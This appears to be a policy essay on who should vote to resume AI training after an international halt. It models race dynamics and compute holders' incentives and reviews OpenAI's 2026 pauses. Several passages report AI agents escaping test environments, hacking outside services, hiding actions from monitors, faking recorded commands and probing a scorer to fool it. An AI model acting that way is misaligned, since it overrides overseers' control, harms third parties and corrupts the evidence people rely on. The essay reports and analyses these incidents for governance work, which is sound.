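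That depends on whether the benefits reach C. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but his paper doesn't address the question. The analysis also counts only people who are alive today, which makes the loss from extinction look much smaller than it would if future generations counted. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Still, the point about poverty is a good reason not to assume that a state with few chips must be more patient. A government that expected cheap treatments soon after resumption could be biased in the same direction as A.

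### Fear of a rival

So far each state has compared its own gains with its own losses, but a rival can add a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

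A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each settles on a safety level of μ/(en), or on complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

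| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity lowers the danger in every case, and more teams usually raise it. A higher μ, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners, also lowers the danger. Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader that can see a close runner-up has a reason to drop its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble.

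These teams each choose their own precautions, whereas a vote sets one date for everybody. That difference matters a great deal. The economist Li Gan separates the incentives in a model of three identical AI labs that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it:

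| What the labs face | Danger a month's delay must remove | Time to the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no reward for being first | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate choices and a race for the prize | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |

Danger here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. The requirement triples from the first row to the second because each lab keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. The last row adds the race, the fear that someone else will win. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is useful for its pattern, not as a forecast. The share of the danger attributed to the race depends on which cause is removed first. Removing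 the race first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the last row and the first, but the race accounts for only 39% if the labs' neglect of the danger they pose to each other is removed before it.

In a vote that binds everyone, identical rivals would be in the first row however much they disliked each other, because no member could get ahead by choosing an earlier date. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Pausing alone lowers a state's security if the rival keeps going. But when ψ is 1 and both sides are equally capable, a halt that stops both lowers neither side's security. A binding vote can therefore remove the race, but not A's bias, which comes from unequal shares.

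A fears its rival again if it doubts that the rival is obeying the halt. Suppose that each year of the halt adds an expected loss, F, from the rival's secret progress. If F equals the gain A already forgoes each year, A loses twice as much by waiting, and its vote comes another three and a half years earlier, in year 3.5, when the risk is 5%. If F is three times that gain, A votes to resume at once and accepts the full 10% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this sort of reasoning, in which officials tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

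The same fear can lead a state with no conflict of interest to vote earlier. If fear doubled B's loss from waiting, B would vote to resume at year 11.5, and the 75% quota would no longer keep the halt in place until the best date. The fear may also grow during the halt. In the two-country model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that secretly resumed would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but under 6 after two years. By then A would have less time to respond to a breach, and more reason to vote to resume before one happened.

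Rivalry can also support restraint if the danger is great enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals, the paper's formulas imply that each state would stick to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Pausing while the rival raced would make sense only if a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, a shared pause and a shared race are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other. A state with a comfortable lead would keep to a mutual pause even if a catastrophe were no worse for it than losing the race, because the pause protects its lead. If A had such a lead, it would vote to resume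 later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and when the hazard is high, only restraint is. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the 2013 paper, but the teams in that paper's model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. States in a halt would watch one another for years, so the newer model is probably the better guide, and openness about capabilities would help them maintain restraint.

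The value of r(t) also depends on what happens after the vote. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If lifting the halt would restart a race, r(t) is higher than it would be for a cautious joint resumption, and every voter, including A, has a reason to wait longer.

### How fast does the risk fall?

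The most important assumption in the timing model is that the risk falls steadily. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research buys. Changing the rate in the example changes the size of the conflict:

| Time for the risk to halve | Best date for the world | A's preferred date | How early A votes |
|---|---|---|---|
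| 1.7 years | Year 9.2 | Year 5.2 | 4 years |
| 3.5 years (base example) | Year 15.0 | Year 6.9 | 8 years |
| 6.9 years | Year 23.0 | Year 6.9 | 16 years |
| 13.9 years | Year 32.2 | At once | 32 years |

The conflict is worst when research is slow but still worthwhile. In the last row, the world should wait for a generation, while A would not wait at all. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the world as a whole would also do best to resume immediately. C would then vote to wait about 85 years, so the concern would be C's bias rather than A's.

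Published views cover this whole range. Gan assumes, in models of labs and countries, that a year of safety research cuts the danger to 36% of its previous level, a rate fitted to the AI Futures Project's guesses. At that rate, the best date in the example would be year 4.5, and A would vote to resume only a year and a half early. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would keep a halt until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades of dedicated research. The conflict of interest is a much more serious problem if they are right than if safety research progresses quickly.

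The risk might not fall at all. Bostrom notes that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it releases a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. Existing systems would also remain in use, without the more advanced AI that might have helped contain their dangers. Suppose this exposure adds a 0.05% chance of catastrophe per year of pause. The preferred dates for resuming then become roughly year 6.5 for A, year 13 for the world and year 15 for C. C's date moves most because C bears most of the harm from waiting as well as from resuming, so a dangerous pause would bring the voters' preferred dates closer together.

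### Beliefs, time horizons and domestic politics

No one could measure the benefit and harm shares precisely, but the logarithm in the formula makes the result fairly tolerant of errors. With a benefit share of 0.3 and a harm share of 0.2, A would still vote two years early. Getting either share wrong by a factor of two moves the date by three and a half years, which matters but would not reverse the direction of A's bias in the base example.

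Disagreement about the risk is a bigger problem, because it looks the same as a conflict of interest. A state that honestly believes the risk is half what others think will also vote three and a half years early. In year 6.9, A could win B's vote by persuading it that the risk was 0.5% when it was really 2.5%.

Testing might not settle the argument. Bostrom considers a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, and finds that such tests can identify clearly terrible systems but can't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% one. The risks that divide A and B are even harder to tell apart. A system with a 2.5% risk would pass 97.5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% risk would pass 99.5% of the time. It would take 28 independent tests to have a better than even chance of seeing the riskier system fail once. Bostrom also argues that states should choose a policy that responds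 to evidence instead of a fixed date. That would be an improvement, but A would still want a policy that allowed resumption at five times the risk B would accept.

The model also gives next year the same weight as the next century. If all states discounted the future at the same rate, each would move its date, but the gaps between the dates would stay the same. Differences in time horizon would matter more. A government that ignored half of a catastrophe's loss because it was too far in the future would vote three and a half years earlier, just as if its harm share had halved.

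Elections could easily make a state vote to resume earlier, because the people who set its vote need not share its average stake. Roussel and colleagues list treating states as single agents among their model's limits, and mention that an American administration is also playing a game to stay in power, on a four-year cycle. If lobbying by chip owners led officials in A to give the gains from resumption twice their proper weight, A would vote to resume at year 3.5 instead of year 6.9, even though its citizens' interests had not changed.

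## Do compute holders have the strongest reason to be certain that resumption is safe?

The timing model assumed that A, the state with 72 of the 100 votes, would bear only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. A defender of compute weights could object that this is far too low for the state with most of the world's chips. An accident would probably begin on its territory. It has the most wealth and power to lose, and other countries would blame it and demand compensation. It may also be the only state able to cause a catastrophe, which would give it a special duty of care.

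These four arguments affect the harm share differently. A state that votes purely in its own interest will vote to wait only because of harm it expects to suffer. The harm it could do to others is a moral reason to wait, but it doesn't change the state's own stake unless someone can penalize the state for it.

### An accident on the holder's own territory

If a system escaped control at a training site, or a frightened rival attacked the site to stop it, the people nearby would probably suffer first and have the least warning. OpenAI experienced a mild version of this in July 2026, when some of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke out of a test environment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised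 the company's research infrastructure. Damage of this kind raises the holder's harm share, so even a selfish voter would take it into account.

The damage also spread well beyond OpenAI. The agents hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One OpenAI model got into the database of Australia's health system (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). An agent with internet access can do harm far from its chips as easily as near them.

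The strength of this argument depends on how much of the expected loss comes from local accidents. Suppose A would bear 90% of the loss from a local accident and 10% of the loss from a global catastrophe, and that local accidents make up 1% of the world's expected loss. A's overall share of the harm then rises from 10% to 10.8%, which delays its vote by less than five months. A's bias would disappear only if local accidents made up half of the expected loss, because its share of the harm would then equal its 50% share of the gain. If a global catastrophe would do a thousand times as much damage as a local accident, a local accident would have to be a thousand times as likely to account for half of the expected loss.

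The argument also assumes that votes go to the state where the chips are. If they went to the chip owner's home country instead, the United States would get votes for American-owned data centres abroad, but the people living next to them would be in other states.

### More wealth and power to lose

The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, far more than its share of the population. If a catastrophe mainly destroyed property and income, its share of the harm might be around 25%. If it received half of the gain from resumption, it would vote to resume about three and a half years early, compared with more than twelve years for extinction. The argument from wealth therefore removes much of the bias for economic disasters.

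A better version of the argument is that another trillion dollars matters less to a country that is already rich, so such a country has good reason not to gamble with what it has. This is the counterpart of Bostrom's argument that poor people should prefer an early launch of superintelligence. If A cared half as much about its gains as it does in the model, it would vote to resume three and a half years later.

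But having the most to lose does not by itself make a state cautious, because the date it prefers for resuming training depends on the ratio of its potential gain to its potential loss. If both double, the date stays the same. In practice the two tend to grow together, since a catastrophe would destroy the same companies and data centres that would profit from resumption. Whaling nations also had the most to lose from a collapse in whale numbers, and they still overhunted.

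A state can lose power to a rival as well as to an accident. At his meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. For him, having the most power to lose was a reason against restraint. That reasoning would be weaker under a halt that also bound China, but it would regain its force as soon as Washington suspected China of cheating.

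### Blame and liability

A state that expects to compensate others for harm bears part of that harm itself. If A expected to pay for 10% of everyone else's losses, its share of the harm would rise from 10% to 19%, and it would vote to resume about three years later. Expecting to pay for 44% would remove its bias. Drafters could strengthen this incentive by writing liability into the agreement, but they can do little about where accidents happen or which states are rich.

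The worst catastrophes, however, would cost more than anyone could pay. In the example, the world loses as much in a catastrophe as it would gain from better AI in 1,000 years. To pay for 44% of the others' losses, A would have to give up its entire share of that gain for 800 years. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect. Liability could therefore make a state careful about large but limited accidents, such as a cyberattack that shut down banks in a dozen countries, but it would do much less to prevent the disasters that would justify a halt. Even after a limited accident, other countries would struggle to collect from a powerful state that refused to pay.

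Political blame doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. Voters notice a disaster far more readily than a medicine that nobody invented, so officials might keep a halt for longer than their country's interests would suggest. This is probably the best reason to think that A would be less hasty than the model predicts. But officials can also expect blame for bankruptcies and lost jobs during a halt, and those come sooner than an accident, which might happen after the people who cast the vote have left office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that in November 2026 Trump had two years left in his term.

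A vote can also spread blame that a state would bear alone if it resumed training by itself. After a vote, the state could say that it had followed an agreed procedure and, under a 75% quota, that at least one other government had approved. A weighted vote might therefore weaken the incentive that its defenders rely on, unless the agreement made each state that voted in favour liable.

### The duty of care

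The remaining argument is about responsibility. A state without chips can vote for resumption without ever running a dangerous system itself. A compute holder would do the training, so it has a duty to be sure the training is safe, and one might conclude that it should also make the decision.

The claim that the holder alone could cause the harm is only partly true. At the rates given earlier, a thousand H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in under two weeks. Many countries could obtain that many chips. Frontier training takes far more. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a handful of states have clusters that large, and most of the chips are American.

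Even if only one state could cause a catastrophe, its harm share would be no higher. The owner of a chemical plant can poison a river that only people downstream drink from. The owner has a duty to them, but will act on it only out of conscience or because somebody enforces it. In the example, a state that ignored its duty would still vote to resume in year 6.9, while one that fully accepted it would count everyone's gains and losses as its own and vote to resume in year 15.0, the best date for the world.

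A duty of care also doesn't usually include the right to decide for the people at risk. A surgeon knows more than the patient and has a duty to operate carefully, but still needs the patient's consent. In a halt, the duty of care is a good reason to make compute holders prove that a training run is safe, but not to let them judge the proof as well.

### How certain does a holder need to be?

A large stake does give a state good reason to find out how risky resumption is. If A underestimated the risk and resumed, or overestimated it and waited, it would lose more than a small state would. A should therefore be willing to pay for far more testing, and everyone would benefit from the results.

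But A only needs to know whether the risk has fallen below 2.5%, whereas the right threshold for the world is 0.5%. If perfect tests showed that the risk was exactly 2%, A would vote to resume with complete confidence and would be right about its own interests. More evidence helps when a holder has misjudged the risk, but not when it knows the risk and accepts it because others bear most of it.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

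No state has had to vote on resuming training, but companies have stopped and restarted it, as OpenAI did repeatedly in 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that in July the company restored limited internal access to a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI had paused the model's use after seeing behaviour that its earlier tests had missed.

OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the attack on Hugging Face, it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

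On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Forlini, the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point to develop further safeguards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold and paused much of its other work on Astra until it could meet stricter security rules, but continued smaller training runs.

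The third stop followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have been offline got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI decided when to end each of these stops.

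| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks | It had strengthened security, monitoring and alignment training |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days | It had fixed flaws that its own agents found while trying to escape |

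OpenAI reported that the stops caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks. According to Forkast, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was still very far from running normally. Other developers were free to continue in the meantime.

In late September OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its flagship model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Mint describes an underlying trade-off between a model that keeps going when a task gets hard and one that stops to ask permission. The model had not caused the September escape, and OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product because of its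 own test results. This is the best evidence in this record that a compute holder can show restraint without an accident forcing it.

Even so, OpenAI did not stop for long. The hold on the largest run lasted 39 days if it began with the shutdown of 20 July, and the other two stops were much shorter. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing some of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. The company appears to have already decided to go ahead, with only the timing left to settle. It launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after determining that the model might be at the Critical level.

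OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions no outside body that approved the August restart. The company announced its October restart on 23 October, three weeks after restarting. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

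OpenAI's grounds for restarting training fell well short of certainty. Before the October restart, teams of agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it leaves open whether agents could reach the internet undetected with some effort.

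A company can also miss its own standards. In August OpenAI said that after a top-priority alert, its staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September the monitors flagged the escaping agent after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Unless it had given the alert a lower priority, it missed its deadline by about two hours. A company can also change its standards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it. OpenAI described the changes as stricter, and most of those it announced were, but it could also loosen the rules without anyone else's agreement.

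Anthropic's response was milder, though its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed precautions at both companies, such as giving new models to selected partners first and delaying some releases. It named only OpenAI as having paused work and stressed that neither company was stopping.

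Reactions to OpenAI's August pause differed. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge dismissed it as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own promises are enough when no government supervises them, according to the technology site tbreak. Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but said the details and follow-through would matter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share some of Neff's doubts about relying on goodwill. He called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He would have little reason to ask for mandatory rules if he thought AI companies' own interests made them careful enough.

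### Washington and Beijing

In late 2026, the United States, with about seven times as much compute as China, was the less cautious of the two, at least in public. This counts against the idea that the capacity to do harm makes states cautious.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that their next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

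Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

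Trump's position counts against the defence of compute weights. Fear of falling behind can explain why a state won't slow down alone, but it is a weaker excuse for rejecting rules that would bind its rivals too. Still, Trump may have doubted that China would obey them. Xi's position doesn't prove a sense of duty either. A state with fewer chips loses less from limits on their use, and it can call for coordination without giving anything up.

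The meeting produced little that would slow either country down. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but The Straits Times said the leaders had announced no major breakthrough, and the Chinese summary promised only greater cooperation on AI. The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

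The most specific commitment concerned weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This is some evidence that the states most able to do harm can agree to limit themselves. But self-interest is enough to explain the promise, since each state would bear a large part of the harm if its own weapons started a war by mistake. The promise also leaves both states free to train models of any size.

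### From companies to states

OpenAI's conduct is only an indirect guide to how a government would vote. In one respect it makes compute holders look less patient than they might be in a halt, because a company that stops alone gives its competitors time to overtake it, whereas a state that votes to keep a halt in force also holds back its rivals. A company that stops alone for a few weeks may therefore be showing more restraint than the length of the pause suggests.

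They are still weak evidence about a delay of years. In the example, A wants to resume about eight years before the best date for the world. Waiting that long would mean giving up its half of the benefit from better AI each year, while indebted companies and their lenders asked it to resume. OpenAI has never faced a comparable choice. Its pauses came early in the work on each problem, when a few weeks of engineering could remove the most obvious dangers. A vote on resumption would come after years of safety research, when another year might lower the risk only slightly and states would have to decide whether that reduction justified more delay.

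Companies and governments also answer to different people. Victims can sue a company, customers can leave it and a government can shut it down, so a company faces more consequences for harming outsiders than a powerful state would. But a government answers to everyone in its country who might suffer from an accident, while a company answers mainly to its investors. So an American government might be more careful than OpenAI about dangers to Americans, and less careful about dangers to Australians.

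Most of OpenAI's stops also followed an alarm: the attack on Hugging Face, the test results for Astra, or an agent that got online. During a halt nobody could lawfully train the next generation of models, so there would be fewer such alarms, although existing models would still cause some. Voters would have to keep waiting without a recent scare to justify it. They also could not train a model, test it and then decide against releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the halt would forbid the training.

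## How far can other states trust the evidence that compute holders supply?

If the purpose of a vote is to find out whether resuming AI training is safe, compute holders might deserve extra votes because they know more than other states, even if they have no special reason to be careful. They have the most capable models, many of the researchers who understand them, and the results of tests that nobody else can run. A government without large data centres would have to judge a resumption mostly from what the holders chose to tell it.

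### How much more should an expert's vote count?

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to votes on a question with one right answer. If voters judge independently and each has the same better than even chance of being right, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them, and large groups are almost always right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely.

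Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 how to weight voters who differ in skill. A voter who is right with probability p should have the weight

ln(p/(1 − p))

A voter with p = 0.8 is four times as likely to call a resumption safe when it is safe as when it is not, so that vote multiplies the odds of safety by four. Independent votes multiply the odds in turn, and taking logarithms converts the product into a sum of weights. The formula gives a weight of 1.39 for p = 0.8, 0.41 for p = 0.6 and zero for a voter who only guesses. A voter with p = 0.8 can therefore outvote three voters with p = 0.6, but not four.

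Compute weights would fit this rule only if the largest holder were extraordinarily accurate. The United States would have 72 votes to China's 10. If China were right 60% of the time, the United States would need to be right 95% of the time to justify a weight 7.2 times as large. To justify overruling twenty independent states at once, each right 60% of the time, it would need to be right 99.97% of the time.

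The formula also assumes that the voters judge independently and share the same goal. (If wrongly resuming is worse than wrongly waiting, the quota should be higher, but the relative weights should stay the same.) Independence is doubtful because twenty governments that all read the same company's test results would share any errors in them. This partly helps the case for the expert, since the other states would add less knowledge, but it also means that one misleading document could sway every vote. The shared goal is even more doubtful, because in the timing model state A accepts five times as much risk as is best for the world.

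### What a biased vote is worth

Suppose a state reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, but in half of all cases it votes to resume whatever the evidence shows. If resumption is safe, it votes to resume in all of that half and 80% of the other, or 90% of the time overall. If resumption is unsafe, it still votes to resume 60% of the time. It is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to vote to resume when resumption is safe as when it is unsafe.

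| State, right 80% of the time | Votes to resume if safe | Votes to resume if unsafe | "Resume" favours safety by | "Do not resume" favours danger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Votes to resume regardless in half of cases | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Votes to wait regardless in half of cases | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

An observer who initially thought resumption equally likely to be safe or unsafe would put the chance that it is safe at 80% after the unbiased state votes "resume", and at 60% after the state biased towards resuming casts the same vote. The biased state's "resume" is therefore no stronger evidence than one from an unbiased state that is right only 60% of the time. Its "do not resume" is as strong as the same vote from the unbiased state, because the bias never produces that vote.

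More expertise would do little to make a state's vote to resume better evidence that resuming is safe. A state that never misread the evidence, but voted to resume regardless of it in half of all cases, would be only twice as likely to vote to resume when resuming was safe as when it was unsafe. Other states would find its better models and tests very useful when it voted to wait, but much less useful when it voted to resume.

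Other states would have to know how large the state's bias is to correct for it. If the state voted to resume regardless of the evidence in a quarter of cases, its "resume" vote would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 to 1. If it did so in three-quarters of cases, the ratio would be about 1.2 to 1. Governments are unlikely to accept each other's estimates of their own bias, which is a problem for any voting rule that discounts a "resume" vote.

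A real bias would also be less random than this one. Other states could take state A's "resume" as good evidence that the risk is below A's own threshold of 2.5%, but they still would not know whether it is below the world's threshold of 0.5%.

### Why an interested expert's reports become vague

Before a vote, compute holders would tell the other states much more than whether they favor resuming training. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) examines how much an audience can learn from an expert who has a stake in the decision when the audience cannot check the expert's claims.

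Suppose that AI has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and that only the compute holder knows it. The other states set a training limit to match the score they expect, but the holder always wants the limit ten points higher than the score justifies. If the others believed the exact number the holder reported, it would add ten to the score. They would expect this and subtract ten, so the holder would add twenty, and soon the others could not infer the score from any exact number it reported.

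A vaguer report can still be believable. Suppose the holder says only whether its score is below or above 30, and the other states set the limit in the middle of the reported range, at 15 or 65. A holder with a true score of 20 wants a limit of 30. It will tell the truth, because a limit of 15 is closer to what it wants than a limit of 65.

A compute holder's reports become less precise as its interests diverge from those of other states. In this example, a holder that wants the limit one point too high can credibly distinguish up to seven grades of safety. That falls to three grades at five points and two at ten. At 25 points or more, the other states learn nothing, because the holder would make the same claim whatever the score. An honest government would also suffer if the others could not tell it from a dishonest one.

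Checkable evidence changes this result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that an expert who can hide facts but cannot forge them may end up revealing everything. A compute holder with excellent test results publishes them. Other states then assume that any holder that publishes nothing did worse, so a holder with fairly good results publishes too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower level of results, down to the worst. The argument holds however far the holders' interests differ from those of other states.

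Other states can infer bad results from a compute holder's silence only if they know that the tests exist and that the holder has no legitimate reason for secrecy. If trade secrets or security could explain a gap in the evidence, a holder with bad results can give the same excuse as one with ordinary results. AI companies do have real secrets, and this has been the main difficulty in letting outsiders check the companies' claims.

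### The investigation at OpenAI

The usual public evidence about a new model is its developer's own system card, which describes tests and safeguards. OpenAI said in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, written when o1 was among its newer models, that its cards include the findings of outside testers "where possible and relevant". Since OpenAI decides what is relevant, a reader cannot tell whether a missing result was bad, unimportant or never obtained.

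Little was public at first about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI had given the exact date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Outsiders got a closer look on 26 August, when OpenAI published its own account alongside an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises that account.

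In its account, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test, and that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents and included no code. Hugging Face had already published a more technical account, with code and evidence from its own systems. If an accident during a halt harmed several countries, they too would have evidence that the compute holder could not edit.

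The outside investigators depended much more on OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent working at the company. A month earlier, METR had listed the access that a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares that list with the access the investigators had.

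| Access METR wanted | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of agent activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
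| Searches of the training data | How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also set the dates under investigation. The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI should resume training would want to know all three. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings except the general scope and terms. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

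The findings also depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its findings significantly. A small sample chosen by the company could have misled the investigators even if everyone had acted in good faith.

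The AI systems also made the evidence less reliable. The agents had faked some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A compute holder could therefore pass on false evidence about its own models without knowing it. The experts described by Crawford and Sobel and by Grossman and Milgrom cannot make that mistake.

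Even so, the public learned something new from the investigation. The transcripts indicated that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

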